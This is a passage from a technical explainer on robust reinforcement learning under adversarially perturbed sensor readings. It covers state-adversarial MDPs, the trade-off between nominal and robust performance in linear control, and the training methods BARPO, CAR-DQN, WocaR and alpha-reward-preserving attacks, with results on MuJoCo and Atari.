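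In Sun and Zheng's continuous grid, most false positions are also valid positions, so a false report can easily change which move looks right. Without an attack, the standard policy averaged 157 and SA-DQN, the version with the smoothness penalty, averaged 21. Sun and Zheng's own policy, which combines the worst-case rule with memory, averaged 163. Scores varied too widely over the ten episodes to show that this policy improved on the standard one, but SA-DQN's loss was evidently avoidable on this task too.

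### Restricting the adversary instead

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues replace the assumption that the task is harmless with a limit on the adversary. In their new model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary may only report states in $B^*(s)$ when the true state is $s$. By the same reasoning as before, the ordinary optimal policy is then the best robust policy, and it can be deterministic and needs no memory.

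In the three-state task, the best action in both S2 and S3 is to stay, so the restriction lets the adversary report either one as the other. The adversary may not report S1 as S2 or S3, or the reverse, because the best action in S1 is to move. The ordinary optimal policy then earns 100 from every state under every permitted attack, so the task is no longer a counterexample.

The loss disappears because the model excludes the attacks that caused it. On the bridge, the same restriction would exclude the false position readings that send the robot over the edge. The definition also requires knowing $Q^*$, which nobody knows for a realistic task, so an engineer can't check a sensor's specification against it. Nothing keeps real sensor errors from crossing the boundary between states with different best actions.

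Li and colleagues reply that the difference between the two models is negligible in complex environments. They give examples in which an attack changes a trained network's action although the optimal action stays the same. These examples show that much of the fragility of trained policies is a defect of the networks, because a better policy could have ignored the perturbation. But to show that the models are interchangeable, Li and colleagues would need to measure how often a policy visits the exceptional states and how much return a wrong action loses there.

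The 2025 paper's analysis also assumes a finite set of actions, but the paper applies the approach to MuJoCo robots, whose actions are joint torques that can take any value in a range. The exact best torque will usually change slightly whenever the state changes, as the best action does in the one-step example. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these robots unless we count nearly equal torques as the same action, and then the result is only approximate.

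### A proven trade-off in estimation

For linear systems with random noise, control theorists have proved that some loss is unavoidable. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, study a vehicle that uses camera images to determine its state. A model trained on a finite set of images turns each picture into a measurement, and the designer uses the same data to estimate how noisy those measurements are. That estimate may be wrong when the vehicle is in use. In the driving simulator CARLA, for example, the measurement errors had a different distribution in rain than in clear weather.

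The vehicle's filter updates its estimate of the state using each new measurement, with a gain $K$ that plays the same role as $k$ above. Al Makdah and colleagues define the filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its mean squared error grows with the measurement noise. They prove that the lowest sensitivity achievable under a given limit on nominal error falls strictly as that limit rises. The Kalman filter has the smallest nominal error, and any less sensitive filter must also be less accurate. At the other extreme, a filter with zero gain has no sensitivity because it doesn't use the camera's measurements.

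The noisy one-step problem is a special case. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the nominal error is $(1-k)^2 + k^2\sigma^2$, so the sensitivity is $k^2$. For $\sigma = 0.5$:

| Gain | Nominal error | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (most accurate) | 0.200 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.213 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| 0 (sensor ignored) | 1.000 | 0 |

The trade-off is strict but very uneven. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts sensitivity by 23% and increases error by 6%. The next step adds three times as much error and cuts sensitivity by slightly less.

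Al Makdah and colleagues distinguish this kind of robustness from adversarial robustness. A change in the noise covariance alters the average over all possible errors, whereas an adversary picks the single most damaging one. Their theorem therefore proves a trade-off in a related problem. The one-step calculation suggests that worst-case errors produce a similar trade-off when the sensor is noisy, but it's only one example.

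### How large the loss is in linear control

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, went further and bounded the size of the loss. The state in their model evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $w_t$ is random noise, and $\delta_t$ is a disturbance chosen by an adversary. The controller sees the true state and pays $x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$ at each step, so it tries to keep the state near zero without using too much effort. Three objectives differ in what disturbs the system:

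| Objective | Random noise | Adversary | Name of the best controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal cost | Yes | No | Linear-quadratic |
| Robust cost | No | Yes | $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ |
| Adversarial cost | Yes | Yes | Mixed stochastic and worst-case |

The average of $\|\delta_t\|^2$ has a fixed limit. To find the mixed controller, Lee and colleagues first replace this limit with a penalty of $\gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$ on the adversary for each disturbance. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) A larger $\gamma$ leads the adversary to choose smaller disturbances, and the mixed controller approaches the nominal one as $\gamma$ grows. A smaller $\gamma$ leads to larger disturbances, and below a critical value $\gamma_\infty$ no controller can keep the cost finite. An algorithm then searches for the $\gamma$ at which the adversary's disturbances exactly reach the original limit.

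The nominal controller relies on a matrix $P$ that measures how costly it is to be in each state. The mixed controller has the same formula with a larger matrix,

$$M = P + P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P,\qquad u_t = -(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA\,x_t$$

where the extra term accounts for the damage the adversary can add, and $P$ itself comes from an equation that includes the adversary. A system with one state can be solved by hand. With $A$, $B$, $Q$, $R$ and the noise variance all equal to 1, the controller is $u_t = -Fx_t$, and the results are:

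| γ² | Gain F | Nominal cost | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | – |
| 20 | 0.641 | 1.620 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 3.4% |
| Approaching 2 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 2 | 24% |

The loss is never zero, but it is tiny until the adversary becomes strong. This controller resists disturbances by raising its gain, so it reacts more strongly to its observations, whereas the controller in the one-step example lowered its gain to resist false readings. Both changes reduce nominal performance, but applying either one to the other problem could make things worse.

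For general systems, Lee and colleagues prove that the increase in nominal cost lies between two bounds when $\gamma$ is large enough. Leaving out constants and some other properties of the system, these are

$$\sigma_w^2\gamma^{-4}\eta^2 \;\lesssim\; \text{increase in nominal cost} \;\lesssim\; \sigma_w^2\gamma^{-4}\nu^{-1}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The fourth power has a simple origin. The gain shifts roughly in proportion to $\gamma^{-2}$, and near the nominal optimum the cost rises with the square of the shift. In the table, doubling $\gamma^2$ from 10 to 20 cuts the increase from 0.0070 to 0.0016, about a quarter.

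$\nu$ measures controllability, or how strongly the inputs can move the state in the direction where they have the least influence, and the upper bound allows a large loss when $\nu$ is small. $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can move the system under the nominal controller, and the lower bound guarantees a large loss when $\eta$ is large. A robot with strong motors acting on every part of its motion should therefore lose little, while one that the wind easily pushes around should lose more.

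These bounds are about disturbances to the motion, not about false readings. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extended the analysis to systems that the controller observes through a sensor, but only some of the new results let the adversary touch that sensor:

| Problem | What the adversary perturbs | Property behind the upper bound |
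| --- | --- | --- |
| Control with the true state known | Motion | Controllability |
| Estimating a state of any dimension | Motion | Observability |
| Estimating a one-dimensional state | Motion and sensor | Observability |

Observability, the counterpart of controllability for sensors, measures how clearly the state shows up in the readings. In the one-dimensional problem, the state follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t$ plus disturbances, the reading is $cx_t$ plus errors, and $|c|$ measures observability. The bounds on the extra estimation error grow as $|c|$ shrinks. They also grow as $|a|$ approaches 1 and the effects of old disturbances take longer to die away. Lee and colleagues checked this for $a = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 4$. The lower bound followed the true loss closely, while the upper bound showed the same trend but was several orders of magnitude too high.

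The one-dimensional result is the closest of these theorems to an SA-MDP, but it still differs considerably. It concerns the error of an estimate rather than the performance of a policy that acts on it, and the adversary perturbs the motion as well as the sensor. All the bounds also assume that disturbances are penalized rather than limited by a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a fixed budget leads to the same dependence on controllability and observability, and their simulations support this.

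They offer an algorithm and simulations, but no bound, for control based on perturbed readings, which is the problem a robot with a compromised sensor faces. In a simple two-dimensional system, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse than either did alone. They also simulated balancing a pole using a camera aimed at one point along it. The lower that point, the less the image shows about how the pole is moving, and the more nominal performance the controller lost for the same protection. In that task, a designer could reduce the unavoidable loss by pointing the camera higher, without changing how the controller is trained.

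## How much of the loss comes from the training method?

Training may fail to find a robust policy that sacrifices no nominal return, even when the task allows one. Li and colleagues think this is why plain worst-case training lost so much nominal return on their four simulated robots. Standard and worst-case training can have the same best policy, but an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps may get stuck before reaching it.

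### Small steps and false peaks

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the network's parameters $\theta$ in whichever direction raises the return fastest, and they stop where no small change helps. Li and colleagues prove that worst-case training approaches such a stopping point. If $W(\theta)$ is the worst-case return, then after $K$ updates

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla W(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + \frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

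The left-hand side is the average squared slope. The first term on the right depends on the noise in the gradient estimates ($\sigma$), the room for improvement at the start ($\Delta$) and how sharply the slope can change ($L$), and it shrinks as training continues. The second term remains as long as the search for the worst reading is accurate only to within $\delta$. $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ measures how strongly the reading affects the policy's gradient, and $\mu$ is the curvature of the adversary's problem.

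So training converges to a stationary point, which may be a local maximum that isn't the global one. Standard training has a similar guarantee, so this theorem can't explain why worst-case training ends up with lower return.

The explanation has to come from the shape of the objective. An adversary lowers the return of fragile policies much more than that of robust ones. If every gradual route from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, the worst-case objective has a valley between the two, and training that takes only small uphill steps can't cross it.

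### Two states and two actions

Li and colleagues work through a task small enough to check by hand. It has two states and two actions, labeled here as poor and good, and work and rest.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Work | −0.45 | 30% |
| Poor | Rest | −0.10 | 1% |
| Good | Work | 0.50 | 80% |
| Good | Rest | 0.50 | 1% |

The discount factor is 0.9, both states are equally likely at the start, and the adversary can report either state as the other. Working is best in both states. A policy that always works ignores its observations, so no false report can hurt it, and it is the best policy with or without an adversary. These are the returns of the four deterministic policies:

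| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work only in the good state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Work only in the poor state | −2.09 | −2.09 |
| Always work | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Suppose standard training starts from a policy that always rests. The policy first learns to work in the good state, which raises the return to 0.22. Working in the poor state increases the return only once the policy works in the good state more than about 78% of the time, because otherwise the system soon falls back to the poor state. Past that threshold, the policy learns to work in both states, and the return reaches 1.03.

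Worst-case training can't take this route. If the policy works only when the reported state is good, the adversary swaps the reports, so the policy works in the poor state and rests in the good one. Even a small step toward such a policy lowers the worst-case return. Working slightly more in both states lowers it too. The adversary can't exploit a policy that works equally often after either report, but the return of such a policy falls from −0.65 to about −0.94 as the share of time spent working increases from zero to a third, and starts to rise only after that.

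Always resting is therefore a local peak, and about a third of starting policies end up at a similarly poor solution. Always resting returns 1.44 more than the worst possible return of −2.09, and always working returns 3.12 more.

The example proves that worst-case training can get stuck even when a policy can be robust without losing nominal return. It doesn't show how often this happens in a network with thousands of parameters, where training has many more directions in which to improve. The adversary in the example can also make any state look like any other, whereas sensor errors are usually limited. For larger tasks, the paper's pictures of peaks and valleys are only schematic, so the evidence has to come from experiments that change the training method.

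### How BARPO chooses false readings

BARPO, short for bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation, still trains the policy on false readings but selects them differently. Plain worst-case training looks for the reading that does the most damage to the return. BARPO looks for the one that changes the policy's action probabilities most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|\hat{s})}$$

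The sum (an integral for continuous actions) is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows as the false reading makes the policy's usual actions less likely. The version built on PPO repeats five operations:

1. Run the current policy on correct readings for 2,048 steps.
2. Fit a value network to the returns, and estimate how much better or worse than average each action turned out.
3. For every visited state, search the allowed readings for the one with the largest KL divergence, using ten steps of noisy gradient ascent.
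4. Compute the PPO loss with the policy's action probabilities at those false readings, so that actions that turned out well become more likely there. A small bonus encourages varied actions.
5. Update the policy on the ordinary PPO loss for correct readings plus $\kappa$ times the loss from operation 4.

Li and colleagues call the ordinary PPO loss in the last operation "guidance". Training takes about twice as long as standard PPO.

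SA-PPO also searches for the reading that changes the policy's behaviour most, but it penalises the policy for that change. BARPO trains the policy to choose a good action at that reading, even if it differs from the action the policy would take with the correct one. When the warehouse robot's sensor is wrong, SA-PPO trains the robot to steer as it would have with the correct reading, while BARPO trains it to steer in whatever way worked well at its true position.

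The KL adversary is usually weaker than one that minimises return, since the reading that changes the robot's steering most may steer it away from the shelving. Li and colleagues justify using the KL adversary instead with a bound. When an adversary finds its reading by gradient descent on the return, the damage is at least proportional to the KL divergence, as long as that divergence is small. But the bound only covers adversaries that try to lower the return, so it doesn't guarantee that a reading chosen for its KL divergence will do much harm.

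The two-state task shows how a weaker adversary can help. The KL adversary always swaps the reports, because a correct report wouldn't change the action probabilities. The policy then learns the same task with the state labels exchanged, and it can improve steadily from always resting to always working. But guidance can bring the trap back. With $\kappa = 0.3$, a small step away from always resting lowers the combined objective, whichever state the policy starts to work in. The example therefore supports changing the adversary more clearly than it supports the full method.

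### Which change recovered the return?

BARPO differs from plain worst-case training in its adversary and its guidance. Li and colleagues tested each change separately and measured worst-case return with the same six attacks as before.

| | Plain worst-case | KL adversary only | Guidance only | Both (BARPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, nominal | 2,101 | 3,675 | 3,699 | 3,684 |
| Hopper, worst case | 1,001 | 1,037 | 1,130 | 1,340 |
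| Walker2d, nominal | 2,095 | 4,287 | 4,206 | 4,732 |
| Walker2d, worst case | 1,270 | 3,473 | 2,496 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, nominal | 1,412 | 3,619 | 4,997 | 4,837 |
| HalfCheetah, worst case | 1,079 | 3,337 | 1,086 | 3,181 |
| Ant, nominal | 1,709 | 3,647 | 5,390 | 5,024 |
| Ant, worst case | 1,648 | 2,659 | 1,185 | 2,825 |

Changing only the training adversary gives the clearest evidence that some of the loss is avoidable. Compared with plain worst-case training, nominal return rose by 75% on Hopper and more than doubled in the other three tasks. Worst-case return, which plain worst-case training is meant to maximise, barely changed on Hopper but rose by 61% on Ant and roughly tripled on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. If nominal return had risen only because a weaker adversary required less robustness, worst-case return should have fallen.

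Guidance alone recovered nearly all the nominal return on HalfCheetah and Ant. Worst-case return was almost unchanged on HalfCheetah but fell on Ant, where the policy traded some robustness for nominal return. These results are weaker evidence that the loss was avoidable, because guidance changes the objective to reward nominal return, which would be expected to increase it.

Adding guidance to the KL adversary raised both the nominal and worst-case returns on Ant. On Walker2d, it raised the nominal return by 10% but lowered the worst-case return by 22%. On HalfCheetah, it raised the nominal return by 34% and lowered the worst-case return by 5%.

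The full method scored higher than standard PPO on Hopper and slightly higher on Walker2d. It still scored 4% below PPO on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant.

The largest recovery was on Humanoid, the simulated two-legged robot. The policy from plain worst-case training scored 551 without an attack, compared with 5,227 for standard PPO, so it had probably not learned to walk. With the KL adversary and no guidance, the nominal return was 6,177 and the lowest return under four attacks was 5,871. BARPO scored 6,615 without an attack and 6,031 under the most damaging of the four. Li and colleagues did not test against learned adversaries on this task, so the true worst-case returns may be much lower.

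These results fit a false peak, but they don't rule out other faults in plain worst-case training. PPO limits how far an update can raise the probability of a good action or lower that of a bad one. It has no such limit when the probability has already moved in the harmful direction, which is where the return-minimising adversary pushes it. Some updates may therefore be too large and erratic, and a different limit might recover part of the return without changing the adversary.

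### Small average errors and large attackable regions

Methods that learn $Q$ raise the opposite puzzle. If the best ordinary policy is already robust, why do networks trained to find it fail under attack? In their 2024 paper on Q-learning, Li and colleagues blame the way training measures error. (The premise is their consistency assumption, which rarely holds exactly.)

Suppose the warehouse robot's $Q$ function is correct almost everywhere along the aisle, but every 10 cm there is a strip 1 mm wide where it ranks the wrong action first. The robot picks a wrong action at only 1% of positions, so it does well when the sensor is accurate. But every position is within about 5 cm of a strip, so an adversary that can shift the reading by 10 cm can always report a position inside one and trigger the wrong action. Making the strips ten times narrower would cut the average error tenfold, but the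 adversary could still trigger a wrong action at every position.

A limit on the maximum error rules this out, because if $Q$ is never wrong by more than $\delta$, it can misrank two actions only in states where their true values differ by at most $2\delta$.

Li and colleagues prove both halves of this for a constructed task with the error measured as

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_p=\Big(\int |Q-Q^*|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

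where $p=1$ adds up the errors over all states and actions, and the limit $p=\infty$ takes the largest one. For any finite $p$, there are $Q$ functions with an arbitrarily small error that leave the adversary able to force a suboptimal action in every state. When the maximum error is a small $\delta$, the attackable states have a total length of only $2\varepsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. They form a strip around the one boundary where the best action changes.

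Training uses the Bellman error, the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, because $Q^*$ is unknown and the distance to it can't be measured. A standard result bounds the maximum error in $Q$ by the maximum Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a Bellman error of 0.01 everywhere still allows an error of 1 in $Q$. The average Bellman error gives no such bound in general.

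### CAR-DQN

Li and colleagues turned this argument into a training method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network). For each recorded step $i$, it computes the largest error over all allowed readings:

$$e_i=\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_i)}\big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar{Q}(s_i',a')-Q(\hat{s},a_i)\,\big|$$

$\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target steady. The loss is a weighted sum of the $e_i$, with weights proportional to $e^{e_i/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the largest error in the batch, and as $\lambda$ becomes very large, the weights become equal.

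The formula compares the prediction at the false reading with a target computed from the true state. The robot never acts from the false position, so the method has no data on what would have happened there. As a result, the method pushes $Q$ to be nearly constant across all allowed readings. That does little harm if the true values barely differ, but at the edge of the bridge $Q$ would average over positions that need different actions.

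The 2024 experiments used Atari games and let the adversary change each pixel by one brightness step. This table compares methods that search for the worst image and gives the lower of each method's scores under two gradient-based attacks.

| | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | CAR-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, nominal | 33.9 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| Freeway, attacked | 0 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| BankHeist, nominal | 1,317 | 1,249 | 1,307 |
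| BankHeist, attacked | 0 | 966 | 1,243 |
| RoadRunner, nominal | 41,492 | 33,380 | 49,700 |
| RoadRunner, attacked | 0 | 20,482 | 43,286 |

The difference is largest on RoadRunner, where SA-DQN scored 20% below standard DQN, while CAR-DQN scored 20% above it and was much more robust. SA-DQN did far better when it used guaranteed bounds instead of searching for the worst image, scoring 46,372 without an attack and 44,960 with one, so the search caused much of its loss. The gains over standard DQN may partly reflect extra training, because the robust methods all started from that trained network and continued for another 4.5 million steps.

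Further tests on RoadRunner help separate the effect of searching for false readings from the effect of emphasising the largest errors. The robust versions in this table use guaranteed bounds.

| Error minimised in training | Nominal | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error on correct readings | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst reading for each step, all steps weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,740 |
| Worst reading, large errors weighted more ($\lambda=1$) | 49,500 | 48,050 |
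| Worst reading, only the largest error in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the protection came from considering the worst reading for each step, even when training averaged over steps. Giving more weight to large errors helped further. Although the theory calls for a small maximum error, training on only the largest error halved the nominal return compared with $\lambda=1$, which Li and colleagues attribute to poor use of the training data.

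In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the argument to methods that learn a policy directly. These methods usually optimise an average distance between probability distributions over the visited states, but Li and colleagues argued that robustness requires controlling the maximum distance. They built CAR-PPO on this idea and tested it on MuJoCo robots. CAR-DQN is meant to fix the fragile policies that standard training produces, while BARPO, which followed from the same line of work, is meant to fix the slow policies that robust training produces.

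### Pessimism that compounds

Training can also make a policy too cautious when it uses the worst case to estimate future return. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a state from the next reward and the estimated value of the next state, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for all the states that lead to it.

Suppose a method replaces each next state with the worst state near it, and this lowers the estimated value by $c$ every time. In a task where every step is alike, the estimate $\hat{V}$ then satisfies

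$$\hat{V}=r+\gamma(\hat{V}-c)$$

so it ends up $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ too low. With $\gamma=0.99$, a small reduction at each step becomes 99 times as large in the final estimate.

For example, a robot 10 m from its goal might move 50 cm per step and reach it in 20 steps. If the learning target is computed as if each step ended 10 cm short, the robot's estimated progress is only 40 cm per step and the trip appears to take 25 steps. The shortfalls add up because each estimate starts from the position where the previous one fell short.

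This kind of training perturbs the *actual next state*, whereas an SA-MDP perturbs only the observation. The two learning targets look similar:

$$\text{next state:}\quad r+\gamma\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s')}\max_a Q(\hat{s},a)$$

$$\text{observation:}\quad r+\gamma\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_a Q(\hat{s},a)\big)$$

In the second formula, the robot is still at $s'$, and the false reading matters only if it changes the action. If driving straight ahead is best at every nearby position, false readings cause no setback, and the trip still takes 20 steps. Pessimism can compound in an SA-MDP too, but only through actions that a false reading makes worse. The 25-step estimate therefore doesn't measure how much return a policy must give up to be robust to false readings.

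CAR-DQN and BARPO exclude the worst case from their estimates of future return. CAR-DQN's target uses the true next state, and BARPO fits its value network to runs with correct readings. This prevents worst-case assumptions from compounding, but it leaves out the long-term effects of repeated attacks.

### What remains after better training

BARPO beat plain worst-case training on both nominal and worst-case return in all four tasks. If the attacks measured the worst case reasonably well, at least part of the loss from plain worst-case training was avoidable. But BARPO still scored below PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, and these results don't show that a better algorithm could recover the rest of the loss.

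Changing $\kappa$, the weight on the adversarial loss, can remove the remaining nominal loss, but at a price:

| κ | HalfCheetah, nominal | HalfCheetah, worst case | Ant, nominal | Ant, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 3,843 | 3,436 | 5,024 | 2,825 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 | 5,596 | 439 |

On HalfCheetah, reducing $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 0.3 raised nominal return by 994 points and lowered worst-case return by 255. Reducing it again to 0.1 raised nominal return by another 296 points, past PPO's 5,048, but lowered worst-case return by 2,432. On Ant, reducing $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 0.3 was enough to pass PPO's nominal return, but it halved the worst-case return.

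This looks like a real trade-off among the policies that BARPO found, but BARPO might have missed a policy that matches PPO's nominal return and keeps the higher worst-case return. Failed searches cannot rule out such a policy, although repeated failures by very different algorithms would make it less likely.

The 4% loss on HalfCheetah also depends on using PPO as the baseline, since the standard SAC policy trained by Nakanishi and colleagues scored more than twice as much as BARPO. If no robust policy can match that score, the unavoidable loss is much larger than 4%, and researchers will never discover this by improving robust versions of PPO.

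## Can robustness be confined to the states that need it?

Most of the training methods described so far use the same budget and penalty weight in every state. The warehouse robot gets the same protection on an empty stretch of floor as 30 cm from the shelving, and it may give up return in both places. If training added caution only where false readings do serious harm, the robot could drive at full speed everywhere else.

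A designer might single out a state because a wrong action there is very harmful, or because the controller can't distinguish that state from others. A state can have one of these problems without the other. If a robot with a perfect sensor is halfway across a narrow bridge, its position is certain, but one bad turn would be disastrous. If its sensor is broken in an open field, its position is unknown, but this hardly matters. Caution is worth the lost nominal return mainly in states with both problems, yet most methods measure only one of them.

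### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

WocaR, the 2022 method of Liang and colleagues, introduced a simple measure of how much is at stake in a state:

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

On the bridge, where crossing returns 10 and falling returns −10, the weight is 20. In the open field, where a wrong turn costs a few steps, it might be 0.1. WocaR multiplies its smoothness penalty by this weight and averages over $N$ visited states:

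$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} w(s_t)\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_t)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance between action distributions. A false reading that changes the robot's steering then counts 200 times as much on the bridge as in the field. With continuous actions, WocaR finds the best and worst action by a 50-step gradient search.

To check that the weight picks out sensible states, Liang and colleagues computed it for a network trained on Pong. In the frame with the highest weight, the ball was close to the policy's paddle. In the frame with the lowest, the choice of action made little difference to the rest of the game.

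They also added the weight to SA-PPO and removed it from WocaR on HalfCheetah. Both methods were more robust with the weight, particularly against the learned attackers SA-RL and PA-AD. WocaR without the weight still did about as well as the older methods or better, so the weight helps but isn't the main source of WocaR's robustness. The test mainly measured robustness, so it provides little evidence about whether weighting reduces the nominal loss.

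The weight can be too high because it uses the worst of *all* actions, including those that no allowed false reading could trigger. For example, it is high where the robot could swerve into the shelving, even if no reading within the budget would make it do so. If $Q$ is the ordinary action value, the weight can also be too low, because it assumes that the policy acts normally after one mistake. Five metres from a drop, a single wrong step does almost no harm, but an adversary that can cause twenty in a row may send the robot over the edge.

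The weight also worsens a known problem with smoothness penalties, which discourage useful changes of steering as well as harmful ones. It makes the penalty strongest in places like the edge of the bridge, where the robot may most need to change course. WocaR partly compensates with its second network, which estimates worst-case values and guides the policy away from risky states.

Under the WocaR policy, the Walker2d robot lowers its body as it walks. This protects it throughout the run, so the policy's caution doesn't seem confined to a few moments. A two-legged robot may be close to falling at almost every step, in which case there are few states where it could safely do without this protection.

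### Weakening attacks that leave no way to recover

WocaR pushes the policy harder to be robust in states where mistakes do more harm. Schott and colleagues do nearly the opposite, weakening the adversary wherever a full-strength attack would make the task impossible, because a policy that always fails learns nothing.

They call an attack $\xi$ $\alpha$-reward-preserving for a state $s$ and action $a$ if

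$$Q_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

$Q^*$ is the best achievable value without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable value under the strongest allowed attack, and $Q_\xi$ is the value of the best policy adapted to $\xi$. If $Q^*=10$ and $Q_{\text{worst}}=0$, then $\alpha=0.6$ permits only attacks under which the robot can still achieve a value of at least 6. Even a strong attack meets this condition in the open field, where the robot can recover later, but only a weak attack meets it on a bridge that the robot has to cross.

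The two methods conflict less than they seem to. WocaR gives a high weight to states where the wrong action is disastrous but the right one is still available, and the $\alpha$ rule can also allow a strong attack in those states. The rule limits the attack only when even an adapted policy would lose too much.

This definition depends heavily on the policy being adapted. A policy adapted to a constant offset of 0.6 m steers 0.6 m the other way, so the rule counts the offset as harmless, although it would send an unprepared robot off the bridge. The version for neural networks has less of this problem because it measures how well a recent copy of the policy copes.

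The value of $\alpha$ also affects which route the policy prefers. When the values lie close to the limit, the policy gives up a better nominal route for a safer one if

$$\text{gain in worst-case value}\;>\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{loss in nominal value}$$

With an offset of up to 0.8 m, taking the detour gains 17 points in the worst case and loses 3 when the sensor is correct, so the robot takes the detour for any $\alpha$ below 0.85. This threshold matches the earlier calculation, in which the detour had the higher average return once attacks occurred in more than 15% of episodes, because $\alpha$ corresponds to the share of episodes with no attack.

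Under this rule, if the budget is so large that the strongest attack reduces every state to the same minimum value, the limit only rescales the rewards, and the ordinary optimal policy is optimal again. Training can still teach the policy to recover from false readings, but it doesn't favor safer routes.

Schott and colleagues illustrate the rule on a grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the top-left corner and −1 for entering any of several terminal cells. Ordinary planning takes the agent to the goal. Robust planning with a fairly large budget makes it so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal. With $\alpha=0.3$, the agent reaches the goal while still allowing for some uncertainty. The adversary changes where the agent's moves lead, but the agent always observes its true position, so the example isn't evidence about false readings.

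### A critic that sets the strength of the attack

Nobody can compute the values in the $\alpha$ rule exactly for a neural network, so Schott and colleagues estimate them during training. Their procedure for false readings has five parts:

1. Keep a slowly updated copy of the policy as a reference.
2. Train a critic, a network that predicts returns, for the case where the attack strength $\eta$ stays constant. Its predictions at zero and full strength give the two ends of the gap.
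3. Train another critic for the case where the attack has strength $\eta$ now and follows the $\alpha$ rule afterwards.
4. In each state, compare 40 strengths and find the largest one whose predicted return satisfies the rule.
5. Draw the strength for this step from an exponential distribution that falls below that largest value 99% of the time. Apply it in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the policy's action.

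Randomly drawing the attack strength makes training much gentler than the rule requires. The average strength before clipping is about 22% of the maximum permitted. The few draws above that maximum expose the policy to very hard attacks.

The experiments with neural networks perturb only observations. Schott and colleagues trained a SAC policy on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps, then for another 30 million under attack. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 kept returns high over a wide range of test strengths, and 0.6 did best. Policies trained at one constant strength did well near that strength and worse elsewhere. Drawing the training strength uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the policy with $\alpha=0.6$ scored higher both with and without an attack. In tests with other attack methods, policies trained at a constant strength sometimes scored slightly higher than the $\alpha=0.6$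 policy at that strength.

These results support varying the strength of the attack, but they don't establish that the improvement came from varying it *by state*. The $\alpha$ method also uses a different mix of strengths from the uniform baseline, with many weak attacks and a few strong ones. A better comparison would use the same mix but assign the strengths to states at random. Schott and colleagues plot only the average strength for each $\alpha$, which doesn't show whether the critic weakened the attacks in the right states.

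The evidence also comes from only one robot and three training runs per setting. The attacks used a random direction or a single gradient calculation. None used a learned adversary, the kind of attack that has exposed weaknesses in other policies that seemed robust. The results are shown as curves rather than tables, so the nominal loss is hard to quantify precisely.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to testing a finished policy. They give every sensor coordinate its own budget in every state, and look for the largest budgets whose worst attack would reduce return by no more than a chosen amount, $\beta$. A coordinate gets a small budget where a slight error quickly makes the policy's actions worse. For example, a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing steadily.

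The exact problem is intractable, so the method uses an approximation that penalises attacks for changing the policy's behaviour. The bound on how far the loss can exceed $\beta$ is far too loose to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the largest penalty weight used, it is nearly two million times the square of the largest advantage, which is the most that any action's value differs from the policy's average in that state. In experiments, the method controlled the loss moderately well. A designer could use it to find which states and sensors need protection before adding any, though the method doesn't itself make a policy more robust.

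### Telling a car when its view is unreliable

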